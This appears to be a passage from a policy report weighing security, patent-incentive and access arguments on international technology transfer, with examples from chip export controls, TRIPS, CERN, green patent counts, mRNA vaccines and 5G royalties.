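Chip controls can be expensive for inventors. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use, more than a third of what it had spent on research and development in its previous financial year. That should trouble anyone who believes that profits pay for invention. A supporter of controls would answer that Nvidia can find other customers, whereas a lost military advantage may be gone for good. Both concerns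 could be valid, and calculating lost royalties will not settle how much security is worth.

The incentive and security arguments also differ on publication. Under the incentive argument, disclosure is what the public gets in return for granting a patent. Officials worried about hostile armies see the same disclosure as a leak, which is why governments impose secrecy orders on private inventions.

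In an attempt at compromise, the Chinese draft would ban the export of certain production platforms for cell and gene therapy but still let Chinese firms license them to foreign partners in ways that the ministry exempts, or use them to do research and manufacturing for foreign clients. Similarly, foreigners could pay to use a restricted AI model without receiving it. The Chinese firm earns money abroad, and most of the know-how stays in China. This suits the inventor and the ministry well enough, but a country that hopes to learn the technology benefits much less.

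### What each argument implies for standards

If the security argument is right, control over a technology should bring control over its rules. Firms that a government cuts off from the technology would lose influence in standards bodies, with fewer of their proposals accepted and fewer of their engineers chairing committees. Countries given access on conditions would adopt the supplier's standards and comply with them, and those standards would demand more safety and more respect for rights than the alternatives. The argument would be much weaker if the excluded country built substitutes and persuaded others to adopt its standards, or if the leading country used its influence only to protect its lead.

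Believers in technological sovereignty expect such influence over standards to fade as other countries catch up. If they are right, governments would refuse or amend foreign standards more often once they have firms that could manage without the foreign product, even if those firms would perform slightly worse. Countries without such firms would keep accepting foreign standards, even if their ministers call for independence.

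If the argument for patents and open trade is right, engineers will bring their best methods to a standards committee only when their employers can collect FRAND royalties. Factories in countries with reliable patent protection will also get more licences and training, and so meet international safety standards sooner. And where a standard concerns conduct, companies will open their records to auditors more readily if the law punishes anyone who leaks them.

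The two sides disagree most sharply about how a ban affects influence over standards. Supporters of national control expect the banned firm to lose influence and the country imposing the ban to keep or gain it. Supporters of open trade expect that country to lose influence too, because its companies no longer supply the market the standard is for and have less reason to send engineers to the meetings. Huawei took part in 3GPP both before and after the United States added it to the Entity List, so both sides can argue from its record there.

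## The case for sharing technology

Many governments that ask others to share technology want to make their own country stronger, which is also why the holders of that technology guard it. Few of these governments are techno-globalists. They want the means both to industrialise and to follow the rules that richer countries write. Some scholars in rich countries favour sharing because they think withholding technology now hurts the country that does it. Advocates of responsible innovation care less about who can make a technology than about whether the people it affects can understand and influence it.

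### Common rules and unequal factories

The first group includes many developing countries, the South Centre (an intergovernmental body they set up in Geneva) and the Third World Network (a research and campaign group based in Malaysia). The German and Kenyan battery plants, where each good cell cost $10.53 and $16.67 respectively, illustrate their complaint. Suppose a committee adopts a harsher safety test, and the share of cells that pass falls from 95% to 94% in Germany and from 60% to 40% in Kenya. The cost of a good cell rises by 11 cents to $10.64 in Germany and by $8.33 to $25 in Kenya. The German firm's engineers may well have helped to write the test, and they know how to dry an electrode so that the cell passes. Supporters of access think it unfair to hold the Kenyan firm to the rule while its rival withholds the knowledge needed to meet it.

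A battery cell that catches fire is just as dangerous wherever it is made. WTO rules let developing countries depart from standards that do not suit them, but a passenger on an electric bus in Nairobi gains nothing from a weaker fire test. Supporters of access can accept this point, because it is a reason to share the drying process while keeping the test. Governments wrote a similar bargain into the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and tried to write one into the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025.

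Rich countries also acquired much of their own technology in ways they now discourage. Britain forbade skilled artisans to leave and restricted exports of textile machinery, as the American technology scholars Lynn and Salzman (2022) recount in *Technology Globalization and Techno-nationalism*. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789 anyway, and within about a year had copies of English spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Switzerland, later one of the firmest defenders of patents at the WTO, had no effective national patent law until 1888 and did not allow patents on chemical processes until 1907. The drug company Roche opened in Basel in 1896, when those processes still could not be patented there. In the twentieth century Japan, South Korea and Taiwan regulated foreign companies so that they would pass on technology to local ones, according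 to Phenomenal World's *Transfer and Transition* (2024).

The economist Ha-Joon Chang accuses rich countries of "kicking away the ladder" by denying poorer ones the policies they themselves used to develop. He took the phrase from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of preaching free trade after it had grown rich behind tariffs. Critics of TRIPS say that it closed off one route to development by requiring nearly every country to grant twenty-year patents in nearly every field. India's 1970 patent law protected only the process for making a medicine, so a company could copy a drug by finding another way to make it. Phenomenal World credits the years before 2005, when TRIPS obliged India to protect the drugs themselves, with making the country a world power in generics. A developing country could not build a drug industry today by copying new medicines,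 as India did, unless it was on the UN's list of least developed countries. *Science and Technology in a Global Commons* (Lynn and Salzman, 2023) goes too far in saying that the agreement stopped India from making affordable generic versions of life-saving drugs, since Indian factories still copy drugs whose patents have expired or that never met India's strict tests for a patent.

Lynn and Salzman also trace the techno-nationalist policies of Germany and Japan in the late nineteenth century to List, so he inspired both the complaint that rich countries deny others the means they used to develop and the policies that do this. A country that appeals to fairness while catching up can still withhold its own technology later. In 2024 Zhu Min, a Chinese economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, told the Financial Times that "it is time for China to export technology",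 citing electric vehicles and batteries. By July 2025 Chinese firms needed a licence to teach foreigners how to make some battery materials. If it was unfair for Germany to refuse the Kenyan firm, it is also unfair for China to refuse such a firm.

### The code of conduct that nobody adopted

Developing countries raised the issue of technology transfer long before TRIPS. *Navigating the WTO's Working Group on Trade and Transfer of Technology* (Syam, 2024), a South Centre paper, dates the international discussion to the first session of the UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964. In 1974, after oil exporters had shown that sellers of raw materials could dictate terms, the UN General Assembly adopted a programme for a New International Economic Order without a vote, though several Western governments recorded reservations. The programme covered commodity prices, debt, aid and control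 over foreign companies, and called for a code of conduct on technology transfer suited to the needs of developing countries.

Some countries were already regulating licences on their own. In 1970 the members of the Andean Pact in South America agreed to screen technology contracts, refuse those with certain harmful clauses and stop local subsidiaries from paying royalties to their foreign parents, a convenient way to move profits abroad. The UN code would have spread this approach. Syam calls it regulatory, meaning that governments would intervene in the market for technology to correct the weak bargaining position of buyers. Buyers were in a weak position because, as Kenneth Arrow argued, they cannot judge know-how before receiving it. A seller could charge the Kenyan firm a modest royalty and then oblige it to buy its electrode paste from the seller at a high price, forbid it to export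 to Tanzania and claim any improvement it made. The draft named fourteen practices of this sort.

Governments negotiated from 1978 to 1985 and agreed on much of the text, but they could not settle three points. First, developing countries wanted a binding treaty, while Western countries would accept only voluntary guidelines. Second, developing countries objected to clauses that held back the buyer's economy. Western governments objected to clauses that restrained competition, the test in their own antitrust laws, which would have exempted most dealings between a parent company and its subsidiary. Third, developing countries wanted their own law and courts to govern disputes, but Western countries wanted to leave that choice to the two companies, and in practice the seller often made it.

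Those disputes might have ended in compromise if developing countries had had something to offer in return. A company that disliked the code could refuse to sell its technology. After the debt crisis of 1982, governments that had been screening foreign firms began to compete for them, and in 1987 the Andean countries abandoned most of their common restrictions. In 1984 the United States had made weak patent protection abroad a ground for trade sanctions. From 1986 the rich countries moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer better access to their markets for farm goods and clothing. Lynn and Salzman say that developing countries signed TRIPS because they needed the rest of the WTO package. Article 40 of TRIPS mentions three of the fourteen practices in the draft code, as examples of what a government may forbid.

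Developing countries tried again at the WTO, which set up a working group on trade and technology transfer in 2001. At its first session in April 2002, fifteen of these countries, including India, Kenya and Bangladesh, proposed a detailed programme ranging from home-country incentives to practices that hinder transfer. But members had told the group only to examine the subject and possibly make recommendations. Syam, who calls the result a "boondoggle", wants members to turn the group into a forum for negotiation. There is some reason to doubt that this would be enough, because the negotiators of the UN code had a mandate and sellers still saw no reason to give way.

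Developing countries may have more bargaining power now. In the Havana Declaration of 2023, the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, demanded faster technology transfer to help its members meet their climate commitments. Firms in a handful of countries hold most patents on green technology, but those countries cannot stabilise the climate by themselves. They need other countries to accept limits on emissions, and also to report new pathogens. That need is the best reason to present access to technology as a condition of common rules and not simply as something that poor countries deserve.

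Western governments are suspicious of China's motives for seeking foreign technology. Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, have all condemned China for expecting foreign companies to transfer it. According to Phenomenal World's summary, they argue that countries joining the WTO promise to respect intellectual property, and that a government that makes a foreign company hand technology to a local rival is helping that rival cheat. Defenders of the practice usually reply that the company can refuse and stay out of the market. Lynn and Salzman are less comfortable with the Chinese example than Phenomenal World is, noting that China asked for know-how while openly planning to help its own companies beat the firms that supplied it.

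Whether such a policy helps a country develop depends largely on how it treats local firms. Alice Amsden, an economist who studied South Korea, found that its government tied support to export targets, so companies that could not sell abroad risked losing their subsidies. Brazil set no such test when it reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian manufacturers from the late 1970s until 1992, and its customers paid far more than Americans did for similar machines. Few governments can impose terms like China's, which companies accepted because they wanted Chinese customers. Kenya, with fewer than 60 million people, cannot ask for nearly as much.

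### What exclusion costs the excluder

Lynn and Salzman's main argument is that withholding technology no longer benefits the countries that do it, because research has spread. China's spending on research and development was about a tenth of America's in the 1990s and close to the American level by 2023. If a field produces 100 useful results a year, a country that produces 80 of them and cuts itself off loses access to 20 and denies everyone else 80. If its share falls to 30, it loses 70 and denies the others 30. This calculation treats all results as equally valuable, though to a military a single result, such as a stealth coating, might be worth more than the other 99. For most civilian science, however, the calculation shows why a policy that suited the United States in 1955 could harm it now.

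Clean technology has developed through contributions from several countries. American laboratories did much of the early research on solar panels, German firms developed ways to produce them, and Chinese firms built on both to mass-produce them, according to Phenomenal World's account of work by the political scientist Jonas Nahm. At its Shanghai factory, Tesla worked with a Chinese equipment maker and an Italian machine builder on an enormous press that casts a large car part in one piece. The technique then spread to all the major Chinese makers of electric cars. Supporters of national control would object that Tesla helped equip its competitors, but the collaboration also gave Tesla the press.

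Reinert makes a similar case about companies in *Open Innovation versus Techno-Nationalism*. "Open innovation" is a term from business research for a firm deliberately letting knowledge flow in and out. Reinert's example is a joint venture that Samsung and Sony, fierce rivals, formed in 2004 to make LCD panels. Each had skills that the other lacked, and both gained market share in televisions. Reinert concludes that techno-nationalism "might turn out to be self-defeating". However, Sony sold its half of the venture to Samsung a few years later, after long losses in its television business. Sharing increased the two companies' combined gains but did not guarantee an even split, and governments that withhold technology worry mostly about how the gains are divided.

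There is more direct evidence on what happens when countries stop collaborating. Simon and Wagner (2025) report that the number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists has fallen by some 20% in recent years, most steeply in sensitive engineering. Their paper was written for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. They argue that blanket restrictions make the United States lose sight of research at the frontier, much of which is now Chinese. The fall in joint papers measures lost contact but not how many discoveries Americans missed, and the pandemic and Beijing's own restrictions probably account for some of the fall.

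Lynn and Salzman also argue from history, less convincingly. They describe how China's nomadic enemies captured its metalworkers to learn how it made iron, how people smuggled out silk technology despite the death penalty, and how Britain's controls delayed the spread of textile machinery by only a few years. They call all these policies failures. The examples are good evidence that technology eventually spreads, which hardly anyone disputes, but delaying its spread can still be valuable. The Byzantine Empire did not get silk production until the sixth century, long after Romans had begun to buy Chinese silk, and most governments would count such a long delay as a success. Even a few years can be enough for a state that is worried about a particular war.

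### What a commons would hold and who would run it

Lynn and Salzman propose a global commons for science, technology and innovation as an alternative to withholding technology. It would consist of internationally staffed research institutions, open to every participating country, and a shared stock of knowledge that no firm could keep others from using. Companies would compete by turning that knowledge into good products. Universities and public laboratories in rich countries already publish most of what they learn and admit foreign researchers, so Lynn and Salzman see the commons partly as a way to give existing practice firmer rules.

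Lynn and Salzman look for those rules in the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for showing that villagers and fishing communities can manage shared resources for generations. The successful groups she studied set clear boundaries around the resource and its users. Members helped to set the rules on what each put in and took out, monitors checked compliance, and the group penalised cheats and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Lynn and Salzman would also bring other bodies into decisions about intellectual property. The World Health Organization could advise on medicines, the UN trade and development conference on poor countries' needs, and UNESCO on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples.

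*Collaborative Advantage* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) presents CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a working model for sharing technology. Twelve countries, some of them recent enemies, founded it in 1954 because no European country could afford the machines alone. Each member state has one vote on policy and sends two delegates to the governing council, one representing its government and one its scientists. Members pay according to the size of their economies. Germany provides about 21% of the budget and Serbia less than 0.25%, which would be about $260 million and at most about $3 million of the $1.25 billion CERN spent in 2020. A committee of scientists, chosen without regard to nationality, judges the merit of proposed research.

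CERN also shows how sharing can create a standard. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, and in April 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain. Two months earlier, the University of Minnesota had said it would charge some users for Gopher, a rival system for finding documents on the internet that was then more popular. Developers moved to the web, which had other advantages too, and within a few years few people used Gopher. A company could have patented much of Berners-Lee's work, but then people would probably have adopted the web more slowly.

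The usual objection to any commons is free riding. Knowledge can't be used up the way a pasture can be overgrazed, so the problem with sharing it is that too few people contribute. CERN deals with this by giving members votes, early access to results and places for their scientists, while everyone else waits for the publications. This works well for particle physics because the results have no immediate commercial value. If a group of countries tried it with the $300 million battery cell, using CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would pay about $63 million and Serbia less than $750,000. Firms in all the member countries could then make the cell without a patent licence. But each firm would learn to dry electrodes on its own production line, at its own expense, and would have no reason to share what it learned. Kenya would get a free patent licence but still not know the manufacturing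 process, unless its engineers had spent years in the shared laboratory. CERN does make that possible for physicists, who can work there while living at home.

Misuse is a harder objection to answer for some technologies than for others. CERN's founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results, which its members can do because its research has little direct military use. Supporters of sharing do not want to publish centrifuge designs. Lynn and Salzman themselves accept, in their 2022 article, that the security threat from Huawei's equipment might far outweigh the benefit of its low prices. The Quincy Institute recommends "smart openness", with precise safeguards around sensitive technologies that have military uses and open access to fundamental research. Many supporters of export controls would agree with that principle but disagree with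 the institute about how many technologies are sensitive. The broad definitions in the San Francisco Declaration suggest that governments currently consider most technologies sensitive.

Lynn and Salzman only partly answer the question of China. They concede that techno-nationalism may work better there than elsewhere, because the state owns or tightly controls the large firms. They say that other countries and multinationals could resist Chinese demands together, but see few signs of it. They hope that a fairer system would give China less reason for techno-nationalism, and add that a commons must guarantee free inquiry and debate, which may conflict with some governments' rules. They do not explain who would penalise a member as large as China or the United States for taking more than it gave. Ostrom's fishermen could shame a cheat because they met him every morning. CERN has used expulsion,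 but against a country it could manage without. It suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and ended its cooperation agreement two years later.

### Understanding a technology and having a say in it

Responsible innovation gives a non-economic reason to share technology. In von Schomberg's definition, innovators and others in society become responsive to one another, and people cannot respond to what they are not allowed to know. People living beside a new battery plant need to know which solvents it uses and where they go. A national regulator needs test results and its own engineers to interpret them. Neither needs manufacturing details such as the drying schedule. Responsible innovation therefore requires more disclosure than most companies offer but much less technology transfer than developing countries want, at least until people want to change the technology.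 A country that wants to redesign a cell for a hot climate, for example, needs somebody who knows how to make one.

The same reasoning counts against rules based on nationality. New America's *How Techno-Nationalism Is Harming Tech Policymaking* (2023) argues that Chinese and American firms develop technology in increasingly similar ways, and that American regulators who focus on Chinese companies neglect domestic ones that pose similar social risks. New America wants activists and researchers in both countries to work on those risks together, but acknowledges that those in China face growing political pressure.

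That pressure raises the question of whether responsible innovation can work everywhere. Possati's *Exploring the Geopolitical Limits of Responsible Innovation and Technology Assessment* argues that it cannot work as its supporters now understand it. The paper also criticises technology assessment, an older practice in which experts, often attached to parliaments, study a technology's likely effects before politicians decide on it. Possati, a philosopher at the University of Twente, argues that both fields assume the liberal world order, the arrangement of free trade, international institutions and democratic government that the United States led after 1945. In Possati's account, that order rested on a balance between markets and states and began its final decline with the 2008 financial crisis. Possati also considers the order ill-equipped to understand or govern global engineering systems,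 such as the internet and satellite navigation, which cross borders, often belong to private companies and limit what any government can decide.

Possati supports the first claim by counting words in 300 papers on responsible innovation and 150 on technology assessment, all from 2017 to 2022. The table gives some of the results.

| Term | 300 responsible innovation papers | 150 technology assessment papers |
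|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 267 (89%) | 76 (50%) |
| Liberal | 72 (24%) | 45 (30%) |
| European Union | 254 (84%) | 103 (68%) |
| United Nations | 194 (64%) | 105 (70%) |

According to a note, each percentage is the number of occurrences divided by the number of papers. "Democracy" would then appear less than once per paper on average, and a few papers could account for most of its 267 occurrences. Elsewhere, Possati treats some of the figures as the number of papers that mention the term. On that reading, 89% of the papers used the word "democracy" at least once, which would make it seem much more central to the field.

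Neither could show what the field assumes. A paper that attacks liberal assumptions would raise the score for "liberal" just as much as one that shares them. Mentions of the European Union may reflect who paid for the research, since the European Commission made responsible innovation part of its funding programmes. Possati did not count the same words in a comparison group, such as papers on transport policy. "Liberal", the word closest to the thesis, was by far the rarest in the table. Possati accepts that counting alone could mislead and also discusses what scholars in the two fields have written. The most useful evidence in that discussion is a comparison of twelve countries by Julia Hahn and colleagues, who found that institutions for technology assessment were weak in India, China and Russia, all of which scored low on an index of liberal democracy. Institutions were also weak in some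 countries with high scores.

Possati borrows a trilemma from the economist Dani Rodrik, who argued that a country can have any two of deep economic globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy, but not all three. Possati says that responsible innovation needs all three, because competition in open markets drives innovation, sovereign states or bodies such as the EU regulate it, and democracy lets citizens deliberate. If so, the programme is impossible. The argument is weakest on markets. Possati says that innovation needs "a certain level" of competition and movement of capital, but Rodrik's conflict arises when globalisation is deep, and his remedy is to have less of it. Possati replies that global engineering systems make deep globalisation unavoidable. But governments have blocked foreign websites, banned Huawei's equipment and cut off chip supplies, and much of the trouble with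 techno-nationalism comes from how readily they can do so.

*Responsible Innovation for Decent Nonliberal Peoples* (Wong, 2016), by Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher then teaching in Hong Kong, argues that if responsible innovation rests solely on liberal democratic values, its advocates must either leave decent non-liberal peoples out or press those values on them. The American philosopher John Rawls used this category for peoples that do not attack their neighbours, respect basic human rights and consult their members through some recognised body, but do not treat them all as equal citizens with an equal vote. An early version of the paper dealt with climate engineering and had "the Danger of Technological Imperialism" in its title, according to its acknowledgements. A project to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could change rainfall in countries with all kinds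 of government. It would be indefensible to exclude some of them from decisions about the project, or to tell them to become liberal democracies before they could object.

Wong's dilemma applies to several proposals for sharing. Dario Amodei's coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims, and Lynn and Salzman's commons would require free inquiry. A less demanding rule might avoid the dilemma by requiring only that the holder of a technology disclose its risks and that each affected society consult its people through institutions they recognise. Rawls's decent peoples could meet this requirement, but a government that jails its critics could also claim to, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

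Scholars of responsible innovation have begun to rethink the subject from the Global South and from Indigenous perspectives. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka et al., 2024), a review of slightly more than 300 articles from the field's main journal, cites such work and lists more than 60 related ideas and approaches, including traditional ecological knowledge. With that much variety, the whole field is unlikely to depend on one political order, but it is also harder to turn into a standard. Critics in developing countries have not always welcomed it. *Responsible innovation goes south* (Pandey, 2024) reports that Indian critics recast it as "business-as-usual". Pandey would rather the field focused more on neglected people and less on its own name and origins.

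## Do patents and secrecy keep technology from developing countries?

The Kenyan battery maker had a patent licence but still scrapped 40% of its cells because the German firm kept its process secret. Defenders of strong patents say this is no argument against them, since a firm that can sue copiers is more willing to teach what its patents leave out. Supporters of access answer that a few countries own nearly all the patents and most of the know-how. Each side is right about some technologies. Much depends on whether a country has the engineers and factories to use a technology.

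### What firms did when countries strengthened their patents

The best-known test of the case for patents is Branstetter, Fisman and Foley's *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer* (2006). They followed American multinationals in 16 countries that strengthened their patent laws between 1982 and 1999, for instance by protecting more kinds of goods or enforcing patents better. They used US Commerce Department surveys to track the royalties that each foreign affiliate paid its parent for technology. Royalties rose after the reforms. Most of the rise came from affiliates whose parents had relied heavily on US patents beforehand, and those affiliates' payments grew by more than 30%. If an economic boom had caused the rise, royalties should also have risen at companies with few patents.

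*Intellectual Property Rights and International Technology Transfer* (2005), a summary by NBER, the American research bureau that first circulated the paper, explains the result much as Ashish Arora explained licensing. A company that moves production abroad has to teach local engineers things it deliberately left out of its patents. If a rival hires those engineers, strong patents let the company stop the rival from using the patented part.

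Royalties can rise without more technology being transferred, though, because a parent might charge its affiliate more for the same technology or use royalties to move profits home. Branstetter and colleagues partly address this with evidence that affiliates also spent more on their own research after the reforms and that foreigners filed more patents, although local inventors did not. The transfer also took place inside American companies, so an independent local firm might have learned nothing and lost customers to a better-equipped competitor. The economists acknowledged that they had not studied such firms. In 2011, with Kamal Saggi, they reported that output in the reforming countries' industries had grown after the reforms, which suggests that the multinationals added more than they displaced.

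The 16 countries included Japan, Spain, South Korea, Brazil, Mexico and China. None was in Africa or on the UN's list of least developed countries, so we cannot apply the result to Kenya without further evidence. Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman (2016) studied when 642 new drugs went on sale in 76 countries, and found that longer and broader patent protection brought drugs to market considerably sooner. Cottier (2024), in *Inequality and Intellectual Property*, cites work by Keith Maskus and Lei Yang, who found that the patent rules in TRIPS raised exports of high-value products, but less for developing and emerging economies than for rich ones. Cottier, a trade lawyer, also knows of no study that shows conclusively that intellectual property causes inequality between countries.

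The economist Pamela Smith had suggested in 1999 why the benefit might shrink in poorer countries. She found that American exports increased with patent protection only where local firms were able to copy the products. Elsewhere, weak patents didn't threaten exporters, and stronger ones mainly gave them more power to restrict supply and raise prices. This suggests that a country gains most from patents when its own firms can already copy the patented products.

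### Who owns the green patents

Supporters of access tend to start instead from who owns the patents. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) reported in 2023 that high-income countries held 79% of green technology patents, China 19% and all other developing countries about 2%. Five countries together held 85%. The same year, the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, published very different figures in *Moving fast with frontier technologies*, with China holding 56% of green patents and the United States 9%. *WIPO IPC–Green Technology Concordance*, by Khan, Bergquist and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, puts China's share higher still. It counts patent families, which are sets of filings in different countries that protect one invention.

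| Count | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDO | The accumulated stock across a broad range of climate technologies | 19% |
| UNCTAD | Seven technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles, 2000–2021 | 56% |
| Khan and colleagues | Patent families in 36 fields, 2023 only | 71.9% |

Part of the difference comes from which technologies are counted. UNCTAD chose technologies in which Chinese firms are especially strong, and counted 33,066 Chinese wind patents against 2,963 American ones. The period covered also matters. According to Khan and colleagues, Japan had 45% of the world's green patent families in 2003 and China had 7.8%, so any total that goes back far enough will understate China's current share. Definitions of "green" differ too. Khan and colleagues compared the three main ways of classifying green patents and found that only 11.3% of the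 families included in at least one classification were included in all three.

The largest differences come from attempts to leave out worthless patents. *The evolving boundary of green technology* (Barbieri, Hötte and Persoon, 2025) tested the usual filters, such as counting only inventions that later patents cite or that the owner has protected in several countries. The filters removed between 42% and 93% of green patent families, and requiring protection in several countries most affected those filed in China, Japan and South Korea. Suppose Chinese inventors file 1,000 patents and protect 50 of them in a second country, while Germans file 100 and protect 60 abroad. China has 91% of all the patents but 45% of those with foreign protection. Both figures are valid, and Chinese firms have had reasons to file at home that have little to do with foreign markets, including a fast track for green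 inventions that UNCTAD says the patent office has offered since 2012.

A patent filed only in China cannot stop a factory in Nairobi from making a battery. These ownership shares are a fair guide to who is doing the research, and perhaps to who has the know-how, but they show very little about who may legally use an invention in a given country.

### Why owners seldom file in the poorest countries

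A patent owner has to apply and pay in each country or region where it wants protection. Suppose the German firm expects to earn $50,000 in a small, poor country over the life of its patent, and sees a 2% chance that a local company could copy the cell and take that business. Protection there is worth about $1,000 to the firm, but twenty years of fees and lawyers would cost several times as much, so it will usually not apply. The European Patent Office and the UN Environment Programme reported in 2013 that less than 1% of the world's clean energy patent applications had been filed in Africa, and most of those were in South Africa. In 2004, Amir Attaran, a Canadian lawyer and biologist, looked at 319 medicines that the World Health Organization (WHO) considered essential, in 65 low- and middle-income countries. He found a patent or an application for only 1.4% of the combinations of medicine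 and country.

There are exceptions. A single filing with the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI) covers 17 mostly French-speaking countries, which makes it cheaper to patent in small markets. Many least developed countries also grant and enforce patents that their exemption from TRIPS would let them refuse. Attaran's critics objected that his low patent count was unsurprising, because the WHO had kept many costly new drugs off its list of essential medicines on the grounds that poor countries could not afford them.

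In a country where nobody has filed for a patent on an invention, a local firm may read the patent document published elsewhere and make the product for its own market. If no firm does, the obstacle is something other than a patent. Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian (2014) found this pattern in a study of new drugs in 60 countries. When a drug had no patent in a country, its inventor was unlikely to launch it there, and often no generic manufacturer did either. Patented drugs cost more but also sold more, and the price difference was smaller in poorer countries.

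A firm in a country without patents would have trouble exporting, since the German firm's patents in Germany and other large markets would stop its goods at the border. Poor countries that import their medicines also depend on patent law in the countries that supply them. In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 per patient. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350, and India's patent law then allowed it to make the drugs. Attaran's count would have shown few patents in Malawi whatever India's law was, but Malawi's patients depended on that law. Since it changed in 2005, a patent owner can cut off a new drug's supply to much of Africa by filing in one middle-income country. Supporters of access have a much stronger case about patents in supplier countries than about patents in the poorest ones.

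### A vaccine without the instructions

In October 2020 Moderna pledged not to enforce its Covid-related patents while the pandemic continued, but it kept its know-how, which makes it possible to see roughly how much each mattered. Its Covid-19 vaccine consists of messenger RNA, a strand of genetic instructions, inside tiny droplets of fat that carry it into cells. India and South Africa proposed their patent waiver the same month, and for this one product the pledge gave manufacturers much of what a waiver would have. No manufacturer brought a copy to market, though some legal risk remained because other companies held patents on the fat droplets.

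In June 2021 the WHO announced a centre in South Africa to develop a process for making mRNA vaccines that manufacturers in poorer countries could learn. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would work out the process, and Biovac, a larger vaccine maker in the same city, would make the vaccine in quantity. The WHO hoped that Moderna, or Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, would teach them, but none agreed. So Afrigen set out to copy Moderna's vaccine, partly because of the pledge and partly because more information about it was public. Stanford researchers had sequenced the vaccine's RNA from what was left in used vials and posted the sequence online. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg made the first RNA, and scientists abroad gave advice. In February 2022 Afrigen reported its first laboratory batches.

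Those batches were tiny, and scaling up took longer. The company had to find a way to make uniform droplets in large volumes, purify them, keep them stable and satisfy a drug regulator that every batch was the same. By 2025 the centre had a process to share and was training a network of 15 manufacturers in countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia. But four years after the announcement, none of them was selling a vaccine made with it. Demand for Covid vaccines had collapsed, and the partners had turned to other diseases. Sinergium of Argentina began leading work on a bird flu vaccine in 2024. The WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that negotiates licences for poorer countries, planned a second phase of the programme for 2026 to 2030.

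The same work can go much faster with the inventor's help. Moderna signed an agreement with Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, in May 2020, and the two companies planned their first batches for July. Lonza had decades of experience, so Moderna's know-how does not explain the whole gap between two months and several years. The Serum Institute of India is a fairer comparison for a developing country's firm, although it was already the world's largest vaccine maker by volume. In mid-2020 it received the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, a more conventional product, with instructions for making it. India authorised the institute's version in January 2021, and the institute went on to produce more than a billion doses.

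Even a firm with a licence and the instructions can fail for lack of customers. Aspen, a South African drug company, filled vials of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, and in March 2022 it obtained the right to sell the vaccine across Africa under its own name. Two months later it had received no orders.

Patents may also become a barrier again once secrecy has been overcome. In March 2022 Moderna made permanent its pledge not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents in 92 low- and middle-income countries, but the list left out South Africa. Moderna had little reason to sue Afrigen while Afrigen had nothing to sell. A Cape Town factory with a marketable vaccine would face a greater risk of a lawsuit. Moderna showed that it was willing to enforce its patents against competitors when it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in August 2022.

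### The royalty on a cheap phone

Secrecy is hardly a barrier to making 5G phones. The specifications are public, phone makers can buy chips that follow them, and owners of standard-essential patents have promised licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If there is a barrier, it is the price of a licence. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge phone makers a percentage of the selling price, up to $2.50 for each 5G phone, and it repeated that limit in 2023.

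If the royalty were the full $2.50 on every phone, it would be 3.1% of the price of an $80 phone and 0.25% of the price of a $1,000 phone. If the cheap phone's maker earned $4 on each one, the royalty would take more than half of that unless the price went up. Charging a percentage would reduce the royalty on the cheap phone. At 1%, a rate chosen here only for illustration, it would be 80 cents. The royalty on the $1,000 phone would be $10 without the cap and $2.50 with it, so the cap lowers the royalty only on the expensive phone.

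Huawei is also only one of many patent owners. Ericsson's published rate is $5 a phone, falling to as little as $2.50 for some cheap ones, and Nokia's is up to €3, or about $3.50. At their published rates, the three companies could together charge $8.50 on the $80 phone, or 10.6% of its price, and $11 on the $1,000 phone, or 1.1%. Few large companies pay those rates in full, because they bargain, go to court or offer their own patents in exchange. A new phone maker in a developing country has no patents to offer.

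Shoppers in Nairobi pay some of these royalties even if nobody has filed a patent in Kenya, because most phones sold there are made in China, where the patent owners have filed many. But a 20% import duty on the same $80 phone would add $16, nearly twice as much as all three royalties together. Royalties are an unfair charge on cheap phones, and they may make the business not worth starting for a small manufacturer. They probably aren't what has kept 5G out of Africa, though. In 2023 only 12% of Africans had access to a 5G network, against 74% of Europeans, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), and cheaper handset licences would not have built the missing masts.

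### What a country can absorb

The same report finds that the lag between rich and poor countries in using finished products has shrunk for nearly all newer technologies. Nineteenth-century inventions such as the telegraph took around four decades to spread around the world, whereas people in virtually every country were using ChatGPT within days of its release in 2022. But making or improving a product is much harder than using it, and the gap between rich and poor countries in those abilities remains wide.

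WIPO measured how quickly technology spreads by identifying breakthrough inventions, meaning new combinations of existing technical knowledge, and timing how long inventors in different countries took to build on them. Indian inventors took 11 years on average to build on a breakthrough from India, while Americans took three. A shortage of skills, laboratories and development money is a likelier reason for the Indian delay than foreign patents, since the breakthroughs were India's own. Because the measure relies on patents, it probably misses a good deal of the learning that happens on the factory floor. By this measure, Chinese inventors built on fewer than 5% of American breakthroughs within five years, during decades when Chinese firms learned to make most of the world's solar panels.

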